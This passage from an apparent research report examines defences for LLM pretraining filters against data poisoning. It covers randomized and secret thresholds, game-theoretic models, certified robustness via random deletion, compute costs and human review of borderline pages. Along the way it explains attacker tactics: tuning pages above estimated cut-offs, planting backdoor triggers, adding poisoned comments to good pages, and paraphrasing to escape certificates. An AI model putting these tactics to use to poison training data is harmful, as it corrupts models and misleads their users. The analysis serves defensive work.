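A secret threshold has no such averaging penalty, because in any given run it works like an ordinary fixed one. But if the developer picks the threshold that produces the best model, an attacker can estimate it by running their own experiments, and a less predictable threshold will usually produce a worse model.

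### The safety margin

The attacker's obvious response is to aim for a score above any plausible threshold. A page that scores 0.6 passes every threshold drawn between 0.4 and 0.6, which brings the multiplier back to 1 under all three schemes. The value of the defence therefore depends on how hard it is for the attacker to gain those extra points.

If the classifier is public, a secret or randomized threshold makes the attacker revise pages somewhat more on their own computer, but it doesn't require additional pages. The extra revision is small if the range of possible thresholds is narrow. With fastText, raising a page's score from 0.5 to 0.6 means raising its average word weight by 0.4, while going from 0.5 to 0.99 means raising it by 4.6. To require much more revision, the developer would have to extend the range up to scores that few pages reach, even good ones.

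A cut-off set by rank, such as "the top 10%", is harder to know in advance. But Common Crawl is public, so anyone can estimate the cut-off from a sample and aim slightly above it to allow for error.

Some pipelines give more weight to pages that score well above the cut-off. Olmo 3's pipeline, for example, repeats its highest-scoring pages, so an attacker has a reason to aim for the top scores whether or not the bottom cut-off is secret.

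An attacker who doesn't have the classifier needs a larger margin. Suppose they test pages on a public stand-in whose scores differ from the real ones by a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. To be 97.5% sure of passing, they have to score about 0.2 above the highest plausible threshold on the stand-in. A secret threshold therefore protects more when the classifier is also private. The margin can also be hard to reach if the text the attacker wants to plant itself lowers a quality score or raises a harm score, as the game theory below shows.

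### The random draw in GPT-3's filter

One well-known pretraining filter did use a randomized threshold. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper on GPT-3, gives the rule in an appendix. A classifier scored each Common Crawl document between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to text that OpenAI considered good, such as Wikipedia. For each document, the filter then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large. It kept the document if

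random draw > 1 − score

This is the same as comparing the score with a cut-off drawn afresh for every document. The distribution had a shape parameter of 9, and in the version the code used, the chance of a draw larger than x is (1 + x)^(−9). It follows that

pass probability = (2 − score)^(−9)

| Score | Pass probability |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 91% |
| 0.95 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
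| 0 | 0.2% |

OpenAI's researchers wanted to keep mostly high-scoring documents but also some that looked unlike the reference text. They chose the parameter so that the scores of the surviving documents matched those of WebText, their earlier dataset, and they report that the reweighting improved quality. They did not present the method as a defence.

As a defence, this rule would penalize careless tuning, since an author who stops at a score of 0.9 needs 2.4 times as many pages as one who reaches 1.0. A careful author who gets to 0.99 loses only 9% of pages. The rule also gives even the worst page a one in 512 chance of passing, whereas a fixed threshold would stop it. An attacker who does no tuning could therefore get 250 such documents past the rule by placing 128,000, which is within the range that Graf and colleagues consider feasible for automated commenting, although the other stages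 of a pipeline would raise the number needed.

### Why a defender might randomize

Several results in game theory show that a defender should use random thresholds, even though the safety margin seems to make them pointless. These results depend on a trade-off in which a text that is safer from the filter is worth less to the attacker. The quality-filter example leaves out this trade-off.

A harm filter that discards documents scoring above a threshold can have this trade-off, because a document with more dangerous detail tends both to score higher and to teach a model more. For simplicity, assume a passing document's value to the attacker equals its score. Suppose also that 2% of good documents score between 0.4 and 0.6, evenly spread, and 3% score above 0.6. The attacker picks the score with the highest average return, which is the document's value times its probability of passing.

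| Threshold | Good text lost | Attacker's best average return |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 3.0% | 0.60 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 5.0% | 0.40 |
| Drawn evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 | 4.0% | 0.40 |
| Drawn with the best weights | 3.4% | 0.40 |

When the threshold is drawn evenly, a document that scores 0.5 passes half the time and gives the attacker only 0.25 on average, so the attacker does better by toning the text down to 0.4. The random threshold weakens the attack as much as a fixed threshold at its strictest value would, but loses only as much good text as a fixed threshold at its average value.

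An even draw is stricter than necessary. An attacker gains no more on average from a score of 0.5 or 0.6 than from 0.4 if the filter passes documents with probability 0.4/score, which is 80% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.6. The filter can therefore use the lenient cut-off of 0.6 two thirds of the time and divide the remaining third among stricter ones.

The closest published model is by Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*. It concerns a publicly known classifier, such as one that detects password-guessing on a network. The attacker chooses how aggressively to attack, the defender chooses a threshold, and the system catches any attack above it. Let r be the attacker's reward from an undetected attack, c the penalty for getting caught, and v the average return to which the defender wants to hold the attacker. If every strength of attack is to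 return exactly v, the defender must catch attacks with

detection probability = (r − v) / (r + c)

The weights in the harm-filter example come from this formula, with r equal to the score, c equal to 0 and v equal to 0.4. Lisý and colleagues prove that in some games the best strategy needs infinitely many thresholds. In practice, a coarse selection of thresholds performs nearly as well, and in their experiments even two gave a substantial part of the benefit of randomizing.

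One study calculated the best strategies for 36 performance curves from a real intrusion detection system. Compared with the best fixed threshold, a random threshold that the defender announces in advance lowered the defender's expected costs by 5% to 20%, and by 15% on average. Most of the saving came from attackers responding with attacks less than half as intense.

The strict thresholds that discourage the attacker also flag many innocent events. In one example, the defender used a threshold that flags nearly 80% of innocent events 13.5% of the time, so that threshold alone flagged almost 11% of all innocent activity. A network administrator can review a false alarm and dismiss it, but a data filter discards the good pages it flags. With a billion good documents for every thousand evading ones, a developer would have to use such strict thresholds far less often, which would discourage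 the attacker less.

Data filters also lack the penalty in Lisý and colleagues' model, where a detected attacker gets blocked and so loses something. In one of their experiments, a large enough penalty stopped the attacks completely. A pretraining filter silently discards a page, and the page's author loses only the effort of posting it. If c is 0, the formula gives a return of zero only when the detection probability is 100%, so randomizing can weaken an attack but can't make it unprofitable.

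An attacker may not have to give up any reward to get a higher score from a quality filter. For example, a claim that one company is better than another can appear in prose that gets a top score, so the attacker's reward is the same at every score. The formula then gives every document the same discard probability, which means discarding documents at random.

### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

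Lisý and colleagues start from a given classifier and ask where to set its threshold. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender choose any classifier. They prove that the defender must randomize, but only needs to randomize over thresholds on the attacker's reward. The probability of each threshold is mainly proportional to how much the reward increases at that point, so the defender most often picks thresholds where a slightly bolder attack would gain the most.

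This model assumes that attackers keep their reward even when the defender catches them, like the maker of a malicious app who earns money until the app store removes it. In pretraining, a page that the filter discards is never used for training, so its author gains nothing. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop that assumption. They also allow for several types of attacker whom the defender can't tell apart, and still find that both sides have to randomize. They assume instead that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, which is reasonable for poisoned training data. Their defender also either knows what each type of attacker stands to gain or can learn a good strategy from labelled examples of attacks, but pretraining developers have few such examples.

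The larger obstacle is that these results require a threshold on how useful a document is to the attacker, which a quality classifier doesn't measure. A harm filter's score is closer to that, at least if the attacker wants to teach a model dangerous facts. But a harm filter is of little use against the backdoor in the 250-document experiments, because the trigger and gibberish needn't look harmful.

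### Choosing a classifier at random

A developer can also pick a classifier at random for each document, instead of a threshold. A page that passes a classifier's strictest threshold also passes all its looser ones, but a high score from one classifier doesn't guarantee a high score from another.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, worked out the best odds for two classifiers. Let p be the probability that the defender uses classifier 1, and let D be the share of inputs on which the two disagree. An attacker who has tuned an input against classifier 1 always succeeds if the defender draws that classifier, and succeeds with probability 1 − D otherwise:

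success rate = p + (1 − p) × (1 − D)

The attacker will target whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender should use each one half the time. The attacker's success rate is then 1 − D/2, however accurate the classifiers are.

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs can disagree on at most 20% of them, so the attack still succeeds at least 90% of the time, for a multiplier of at most 1.11. More accurate classifiers agree more often, so choosing between them at random protects less. In an experiment on emails from the company Enron, randomizing between two spam classifiers made them harder to reverse-engineer, but the advantage likewise faded when both had learned from more data, and data filters usually learn from a lot of data.

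Vorobeychik and Li reach nearly the opposite conclusion for attackers who don't pick individual inputs. Against them, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier every time instead of randomizing. The best policy was typically either an even split or no randomization. The operator of a crawler tarpit is close to this untargeted attacker, while an author who tunes single pages is close to the targeted one.

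Their model covers only two classifiers, and its attacker tunes each input against just one. They point out that an input that fools both will succeed whichever one the defender draws. If the filters are public, an attacker can test directly whether an input fools both.

When the attacker has only one of the two classifiers, choosing one at random for each page compares well with requiring both to admit it. Suppose each classifier keeps 80% of good pages, their mistakes on good pages are independent, and 20% of the pages tuned against one also fool the other. Requiring both keeps 64% of good pages and lets through 20% of the tuned pages, a multiplier of 5. Choosing at random lets through 60% of the tuned pages, a multiplier of 1.67, but it keeps 80% of good pages, the same as a single classifier, and only one classifier has to score each page.

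Two other theoretical studies favour randomizing but fit data filters less well. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any fixed image classifier, some random mixture of classifiers performs better in the worst case. Its attacker can make only changes too small to see and is penalized slightly for each unnecessary one, whereas someone who writes a whole web page can change as much as they like. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets both the classifier and the attacker choose at random, and reports a better balance between detection and false alarms on spam and malicious PDF files than earlier secure classifiers. The game assumes that both sides move at the same time and know each other's objectives, but an attacker studies the public filter before writing anything, and the developer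 knows very little about the attacker's objectives. The game also has a stable solution only under certain mathematical conditions.

### Measured effects

None of the experiments on randomized classifiers used a pretraining filter. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) reported the largest effect, in a test of spam filters on 2,000 emails. A single classifier's accuracy fell to 66.1% under an attack optimized against it, while a defence that switched at random between two classifiers kept 86.8% accuracy.

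*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes a defence for support vector machines, which separate two classes by a weighted sum of features. The defence adds random noise to the weights, with as much variation as possible for a given accuracy. The attacker sends queries to the classifier, trains an imitation on the answers, and uses it to design inputs that evade the original. On some datasets the noise lowered the evasion rate only from 80% to 65%. Miller and colleagues explain that a randomized classifier which stays accurate still answers most of the attacker's queries correctly, so the attacker can still train a good imitation.

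Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested a defence very close to a threshold redrawn for each document. An ensemble of 50 classifiers voted on each input, and the system accepted the input with a probability equal to the share of votes in its favour. This is the same as comparing the vote share with a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The five datasets included phishing websites and the mouse movements of people and bots. The attacker learned from the system's accept and reject decisions, and in a second test also allowed for the randomness.

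| Randomized defence | Success or error rate without it | With it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alternating spam filters | 33.9% | 13.2% | 2.6 |
| Mixture of image classifiers (Pinot and colleagues) | 58% | 45% | 1.3 |
| Noisy weights, some datasets | 80% | 65% | 1.2 |
| Random vote, unsuspecting attacker | about 97% | about 74% | 1.3 |
| Random vote, attacker who allows for it | about 97% | about 92% | 1.1 |

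The first two rows count all errors under attack, including some that would have happened without an attack. The second row should also be read with caution because random defences are easy to overrate. Boytsov and colleagues' randomized ensemble, for example, lost most of its accuracy to an attack designed for it. The last two rows show the same pattern on a smaller scale, as most of the protection disappeared once the attacker expected random answers.

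The noisy weights and the random votes work partly by returning misleading outputs to an attacker who probes the system. A pretraining filter returns no outputs to the attacker, so randomness can't mislead them this way. If the classifier is public, the attacker can compute exact scores on a private copy, and random draws inside the developer's pipeline don't affect those scores. The multipliers for these two defences would therefore probably be lower for a public quality filter. Randomized smoothing also relies on random draws, but it uses them to prove that a classifier is robust and doesn't require secrecy.

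### What has to stay secret

Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key. Sethi and colleagues cite it as an objection to defences that rely on obscurity. A developer could answer that the threshold is the key and that everyone may know the classifier. But a threshold is a poor key because an attacker doesn't have to match it exactly, as they would a password, and can pass with any score above it.

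Secret thresholds make filters harder for outsiders to audit. *Olmo 3* and *The FineWeb Datasets* report their thresholds so that other researchers can rebuild the data and check what the filters removed. If the threshold is hidden, outsiders can't calculate what share of pages on a given subject or in a given dialect the filter keeps.

Developers can disclose much more about randomized thresholds, because only the draws have to stay secret. In the games that Lisý and colleagues analysed, defenders who announced their probabilities in advance saved 15% on average, compared with 9% for those who moved at the same time as the attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau find that the defender's best strategy already accounts for the worst case, so an attacker gains nothing from learning the probabilities. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*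 (2015) similarly separates what a classifier learns from the random decisions that a defender bases on it under practical constraints. A developer could publish the classifier and the distribution of cut-offs, and an auditor could then compute the share of any set of pages that the filter is expected to keep by averaging their pass probabilities.

Even the draws need to stay secret only until the crawl ends, since nobody can change a page after the crawler has collected it. If the draws come from a random number generator with a recorded starting value, the developer can publish that value with the dataset, and anyone can repeat the run exactly. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the value beforehand would also prove that the developer didn't choose it afterwards to get a convenient result.

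Redrawing the threshold for each run makes the amount of training data vary between runs. If one run keeps the top 8% of documents and another the top 12%, the second dataset is 50% larger, and a comparison of models trained on the two would partly measure that difference in size. Redrawing the threshold for each document avoids this problem because the differences average out over billions of pages, but it lets an attacker make up for a low pass rate by placing more pages.

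The theory supports randomizing most strongly for harm filters, and outsiders also have good reason to check what those filters remove. The Anthropic researchers who filtered out weapons information published their threshold and its effect on ordinary chemistry and biology. If they had kept the threshold secret, readers would have had to trust their claim that it removed little else. If they had instead drawn thresholds at random from a published distribution, readers could still have checked the average effect, but the strictest thresholds would have removed some harmless chemistry that a fixed one would have kept.

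## Certified robustness for text classifiers

Hiding or randomizing a threshold does little against an attacker who can push a page's score well above it. Certified robustness sets a proven limit on how far a given number of edits can push the score, and it doesn't rely on secrecy. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows the classifier, the method of proof and the source of the random numbers, and who has unlimited computing power.

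A certificate for a text x is a guarantee that

f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ within r edits of x

Here f is the classifier's decision, and an edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Each text has its own certified radius r, which may be 6 for a page that the classifier keeps with high confidence and 0 for a borderline one.

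A certified decision can still be wrong. The certificate doesn't cover texts more than r edits away, and a text without a certificate may still be robust, because the proofs are conservative.

A certificate can force a classifier to make a mistake. Huang and colleagues give the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which are one edit apart but opposite in meaning. If a sentiment classifier has a certified radius of 1 on the first sentence and labels it correctly, it must get the second one wrong. On the beekeeper's page, one edit can turn a safe dose of oxalic acid into a harmful one, and a filter with a certificate for that page must give both versions the same label.

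The experiments below used news stories, reviews, emails and malware. None of them certified a pretraining filter.

### Worst-case edits to a linear filter

For a filter that adds up word weights, as fastText in effect does, the proof is simple arithmetic. Let w_i be the weight of word i on the page, w_max the highest weight in the vocabulary, and t the average weight a page needs to pass. Replacing word i can raise the page's total by at most w_max − w_i, and the worst k substitutions replace the k words with the lowest weights. A rejected page therefore stays rejected after any k substitutions if

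sum over all words of (w_i − t) + sum over the k lowest words of (w_max − w_i) < 0

Suppose a page has 1,000 words that each weigh −0.5, the cut-off is an average of 0, and the highest weight in the vocabulary is 4. The total is −500 and each substitution adds at most 4.5, so 111 substitutions can't get the page accepted but 112 might. An insertion adds at most 4 and a deletion 0.5, so the certificate also covers those. Real fastText filters also give weights to short runs of words. A substitution changes every run that contains the word, and the bound has to include those changes, which makes the radius smaller.

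This certificate takes almost no computation, and its radius grows with the length of the page. But the radius also depends on the word with the most extreme weight in the vocabulary. If a single word weighed 40 instead of 4, the radius would drop from 111 to 12, even if that word rarely appeared.

In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so the effects of individual words can no longer simply be added. Interval bound propagation replaces each number with a range. It starts with the range of values each input could take after an allowed substitution, then calculates a range for the output of each layer. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, then 2a − 3b is between −1 and 4. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which gives a range of 0 to 4. If the whole range of the final score lies on one side of the threshold, no allowed substitution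 can change the decision.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, explain why this method is hard to use on text. If any word may replace any other at any position, the ranges have to cover every possible text of that length, so the method can't certify anything. Earlier researchers therefore only allowed substitutions from a short list of synonyms for each word. The ranges also assume a fixed number of words, so the guarantee doesn't cover a text with even one word inserted.

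### Random deletion, step by step

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common answer. *RS-Del* introduced a version for malware detection that alters a file only by deleting parts of it. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extended the method to ordinary text and to more than two classes. The procedure has five steps:

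1. Go through the text and delete each word with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Classify what remains, using a classifier trained on texts shortened in the same way.
3. Do this for 1,000 copies. The most common answer is the decision.
4. Classify another 4,000 copies and count how many agree with the decision. From that count, calculate a lower limit μ on the true share of agreeing copies, with 95% confidence.
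5. Convert μ into a radius.

The last step rests on a short argument. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. If the random deletions happen to remove all r of those positions, the copy is the same as one made from the original text. This happens with probability p^r. The classifier's answers can differ only on the other copies, so

vote share after r edits ≥ μ − (1 − p^r)

With two classes, the decision holds as long as the vote share stays above one half. Solving for r gives

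certified radius = log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down

Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of the three. With more than two classes, the term 3/2 − μ in the formula becomes (2 + μ′ − μ)/2, where μ′ is an upper limit on the runner-up class's share of the votes.

| Share of copies that agree | 80% deletion | 90% deletion | 95% deletion | 99% deletion |
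|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 edit | 2 edits | 5 edits | 28 edits |
| 90% | 2 edits | 4 edits | 9 edits | 50 edits |
| 100% | 3 edits | 6 edits | 13 edits | 68 edits |

The bottom row shows the maximum number of edits that can be certified. At 90% deletion, even a unanimous vote certifies only 6 edits. The formula doesn't include text length, so this limit is the same for a short comment and a 10,000-word article.

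To certify 100 edits, a developer needs a deletion rate p for which p^100 is at least one half, which means deleting about 99.3% of the words. That leaves about 7 words in each copy of a 1,000-word page, and the classifier still has to give practically every copy the same answer. In general, certifying r edits on a page of n words leaves at most about 0.69 × n/r words to classify. To certify changes to a tenth of the words, the classifier therefore has to recognise a text of any length from about seven randomly chosen words.

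Malware detectors can use such high deletion rates because program files are long, with far more bytes than web pages have words. A file of 250 kilobytes has about 1,250 bytes left after 99.5% deletion. At that rate, the detector in *RS-Del* was 96.5% accurate, compared with 98.9% without smoothing, and its median certified radius was 137 bytes, just below the maximum of 138.

### Accuracy and radius on five kinds of text

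Huang and colleagues tested CERT-ED on news stories labelled by topic (AG-News), film reviews labelled as positive or negative (IMDB), emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and two collections of unreliable or satirical news. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a language model based on BERT. The last three columns each give the accuracy and the median certified radius.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | 90% deletion | 95% deletion | 99% deletion |
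|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7%, 3 edits | 87.8%, 3 edits | 25.1%, 0 edits |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2 edits | 85.6%, 3 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits |
| Spam email | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 6 edits | 97.8%, 10 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3%, 6 edits | 96.1%, 10 edits | 86.9%, 19 edits |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2%, 5 edits | 92.1%, 8 edits | 85.8%, 16 edits |

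Spam is easy to recognise from a few words, so deleting 95% of an email hardly affects the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy is lower on film reviews because a single adjective or a "not" can decide the verdict. At 99% deletion, most news stories have no words left, and the classifier does no better than guessing among four topics.

Quality filters probably resemble the spam detector more than the film-review classifier, because they respond to vocabulary and style across a whole page. If so, a smoothed quality filter might lose little accuracy at 90% deletion, but its certificates would still cover at most six edits.

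Smoothing also helped against attacks that could make more edits than the certificate covers. Huang and colleagues tried five attacks, including the word-substitution attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?*. That attack changed RoBERTa's decision on 63% of the emails the model had classified correctly, but smoothing cut this share to about 2%, a factor of about 35. Smoothing reduced the share from 92% to 39% on film reviews, a factor of 2.4, and by a factor of 2.0 on news topics.

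These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. Huang and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes and counted a timeout as a failure. Smoothing increased the average time for an attack on a review from 12 seconds to 173, and someone preparing a web page has much more than ten minutes. Four of the six malware attacks in the *RS-Del* experiments also produced files well outside the certified distance, so real attackers don't necessarily limit themselves to a few edits.

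### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate wastes the extra evidence in a long document. In November 2025, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, introduced a rate that rises with length:

deletion rate = max(minimum rate, 1 − k / number of words)

Above a certain length, each copy then has about k words left, regardless of the original's length. For the spam emails, with a minimum rate of 90%, k was 23. A 1,000-word email would lose 97.7% of its words, which raises the ceiling from 6 substitutions to 29. The proof is harder than for a fixed rate because inserting or deleting a word also changes the rate, but it still covers all three kinds of edit.

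A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of document lengths. The table gives each method's accuracy and mean certified radius. The first two methods use a rate or minimum rate of 90%.

| Texts | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 58.6%, 0.75 edits | 57.0%, 0.99 edits | 56.2%, 0.77 edits |
| Film reviews | 88.3%, 2.35 edits | 88.0%, 2.86 edits | 88.1%, 2.77 edits |
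| Spam email | 97.8%, 5.03 edits | 97.7%, 6.25 edits | 96.9%, 12.35 edits |
| Unreliable news | 98.2%, 4.94 edits | 97.9%, 5.65 edits | 95.1%, 10.69 edits |

Much of the improvement from AdaptDel+ seems to come from deleting more words. With its minimum deletion rate raised to 95%, plain AdaptDel reached a mean radius of 11.58 edits on spam at 97.7% accuracy, and 9.64 edits on unreliable news at 96.2%. Adapting to length helps modestly on these texts, few of which are very long. It could help more on web pages, whose lengths vary more.

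The Yelp results suggest that smoothing could lower the accuracy of filters that grade pages on a scale. Smoothing lowered accuracy from 69% to between 56% and 59% when the task was to predict a rating from one to five stars, which resembles grading educational value from 0 to 5. FineWeb-Edu's filter has an easier task, because it only needs to separate grades below 3 from the rest.

### Certificates without thousands of copies

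Classifying 5,000 copies of every document is slow, and several groups have looked for shortcuts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate the most that one edit can change the difference between the scores of the top two classes. If that limit is G, then

certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / G, rounded down

This method extends the linear bound to convolutional networks, an older design that processes text through a short sliding window. The network processes the text once, and there is no sampling error. With ordinary training, however, G is so large that the certificates are useless. In one test on sentences from film reviews, an ordinary network was 89% accurate, had a G of about 2,850 and got no certificates. A network trained to keep G at 1 was 63% accurate and got certificates for 7% of the sentences.

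The radii are also smaller than they look, because each edit in these experiments is a single character. On AG-News, the best version was 74.8% accurate. It certified correct decisions on 38.8% of stories for one changed character and on 13.9% for two. An actual attack with two changes left 46.5% of stories correctly classified, so the bound is far from tight. The method doesn't work for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial on this family of methods, still describes it as a first step for text.

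In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the sampling with direct calculation for images, which cut the compute needed for a certificate nearly tenfold.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski's *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026) goes further but gives up part of the guarantee. It runs the full procedure only on a few hundred sample documents and uses the results to set a confidence level. The system then approves any decision whose confidence exceeds that level on a single noisy copy. The proof shows that, averaged over many inputs, at most 5% of the time will the system approve a decision that an attacker has changed. The paper tests this on AG-News, with CERT-ED as the full method. The second column gives the share of stories the full method certified, and the third gives the share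 the shortcut approved.

| Words inserted | CERT-ED | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest high-volume content pipelines as one use for their method, but a guarantee about the average error rate is a poor fit for poisoned training data. In a corpus of a billion good documents and a thousand evading ones, a 5% error rate allows about 50 million wrong approvals, so all thousand evading documents could get through without breaking the guarantee. The method also assumes that attackers can edit documents but not influence which ones arrive, whereas anyone can add new pages to the web.

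### Admitting only certified documents

Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the usual way to apply a certificate, which is to use the classifier's decision if it is certified and otherwise abstain. A data filter following this rule admits a document only if the classifier labels it acceptable and that label is certified at a chosen radius r.

The rule blocks every text made from a rejected document by r or fewer edits. Suppose the filter rejects document A, and an attacker changes it into document B with r or fewer edits. If B had a certificate for "keep" at radius r, the filter's decision would be "keep" for every text within r edits of B, including A. But the filter rejected A, so B can't have the certificate.

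With random deletion, the rule amounts to a stricter threshold on the share of copies the classifier labels "keep". At 90% deletion, three edits can change that share by at most 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percentage points. A document that starts just below 50% can't get above 77.1% with three edits, so a filter that requires 77.1% has a proven margin of three edits. A six-edit margin requires a threshold of 96.9%.

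The guarantee isn't absolute, because at 95% confidence, sampling error can give a document too large a radius up to 5% of the time. If all of an attacker's lightly edited texts got past the old filter and at most one in twenty gets past the new one, the effort multiplier is at least 20. Raising the confidence level barely reduces the radius when the vote is unanimous. With 4,000 copies in agreement, the radius at 90% deletion is still 6 even if the developer allows an error rate of only one in a million.

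The rule also discards good documents whose radii are too small. If the news stories in the table above were good documents and CERT-ED's certificates decided admission, requiring a radius of 3 would lose 38% of them and a radius of 5 would lose 85%. Discarding the same shares at random would give multipliers of 1.6 and 6.8. Certification does much better against attackers who make three or five edits to a rejected text, but attackers who make more edits only have to reach the higher vote share. They can do the extra work on their own computers without placing more documents.

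Longer documents would do better. For spam emails at 90% deletion, the median radius was 6, the highest possible, so a rule requiring a certified radius of six edits would keep at least half of them. Still, no filter developer would accept losing close to half of the good text to protect against six changed words.

*RS-Del* shifts protection towards the decisions that attackers want to change. Malware authors want to make malicious files look harmless and have little reason to do the reverse, so Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to call a file malicious. This raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582, with no loss of accuracy. A data filter could similarly keep a document only if at least 95% of its copies vote "keep". At 90% deletion, a document with no "keep" votes would then stay out after any 28 edits. Documents closer to the threshold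 would be protected against fewer edits, and the filter would lose good documents that got only 90% of the vote.

### Computing power for a certified filter

At 90% deletion, each copy has about a tenth of the original words, so classifying 5,000 copies takes roughly as much compute as classifying the full document 500 times. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which doesn't use repeated copies, took 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model. Running it 500 times would take about four times as much compute as training. At 95% deletion, filtering would take about twice as much as training, and at 99% about two fifths as much.

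Measured running times are just as discouraging. On one A100 graphics processor, CERT-ED took between 2.4 and 5.8 seconds per document, depending on the collection. At those speeds, the 9.7 billion pages that reached Olmo 3's quality filter would take between 6 and 16 million processor hours. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored all of FineWeb in 6,000 processor hours, though on faster processors.

A developer could greatly reduce this compute. The 1,000 copies used to choose the label are unnecessary if the filter only has to test whether a document can be certified as "keep". The certified filter could also run last, on the tenth of pages that a simple quality filter has already selected. Most of the remaining 4,000 copies add little when the vote is one-sided. If 100 copies all receive the same label, they also certify six edits at 90% deletion and 95% confidence, and one copy with a different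 label lowers that to five. Using 100 copies for a tenth of the pages reduces the compute to about the same 0.83% of training. However, using fewer copies either loses more good documents whose vote share is close to the required level or weakens the guarantee. Compute is therefore a serious obstacle to certifying large radii for every page, but a developer could feasibly certify small radii for selected pages.

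### New documents, comments and wrong decisions

All these guarantees start with a text that the filter already classifies correctly, and limit what an attacker can achieve by changing it slightly. This setup fits malware well, because the attacker has a working program and wants to disguise it without breaking it. It also fits someone who wants to get a particular text past a harm filter with few or no changes. But an attacker who wants a model to learn a false claim can write a new page from scratch. That page doesn't have to resemble any text the filter already rejects, so the certificate doesn't restrict what the attacker writes.

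Even attackers who start from a rejected text can have a language model paraphrase it. On a 1,000-word page, this could change hundreds of words, while the certificates above cover changes to between 6 and about 30. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

Certification can also help the attacker, as in the comment attack that Graf and colleagues tested. The pages in that attack are mostly good ones that the filter would have kept anyway. A certificate for such a page would guarantee that adding the comment doesn't change the decision from "keep" to "discard", but the filter can catch the poison only if the decision does change. Such a certificate would also require heavy deletion, because a comment of 37 words amounts to 37 insertions, and certifying that many edits of any kind would take a deletion rate of about 98%.

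Restricting the random changes to the part of a page that strangers can write would preserve more accuracy, but it wouldn't solve this problem. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports a test on a classifier of combined text and images. Replacing words at random throughout the text, at a rate of 50%, lowered the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 3.8%. Applying the same rate only to words added at the end lowered it to 88.8%. For a web page, this approach would guarantee that the comments don't affect the decision, with less loss of accuracy.

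A certificate can also protect a wrong decision. The filters Zhang and colleagues tested tended to score fluent text with planted errors above ordinary web pages. If nearly every shortened copy of such a text looks like good prose to the filter, the text will get the largest radius the method allows. A rule that admits only certified documents would let it in while discarding pages without planted errors whose writing is more uneven.

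Random deletion probably makes false text harder to detect. With 90% of the words deleted, few complete statements survive, so a classifier can't check whether a date is right or whether one step of an argument follows from the last. The unreliable-news classifier was still 98% accurate, which suggests that it recognises the vocabulary and style of unreliable sources. A false story written in the style of a good newspaper would probably pass, and a certificate would only guarantee that changing a few of its words wouldn't change the classification.

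## Human review of borderline documents

A person can look up a date to check whether it is right, which a certified classifier can't do. But people are far slower than any program in the pipeline, so they can read only a tiny share of the documents. The usual approach is to let the filter decide the clear cases and send people the borderline documents, whose scores fall close to the threshold. Researchers call this classification with a reject option, where "reject" means that the classifier declines to decide, not that it discards the document.

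### How wide to make the band

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Give every wrong decision a cost of 1 and every review a cost of c. A classifier that is 90% sure is wrong one time in ten, so letting it decide costs 0.1 on average, and a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If p is the probability that a document is good, the rule in the form given by *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) is

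keep if p > 1 − c; escalate if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c; discard if p < c

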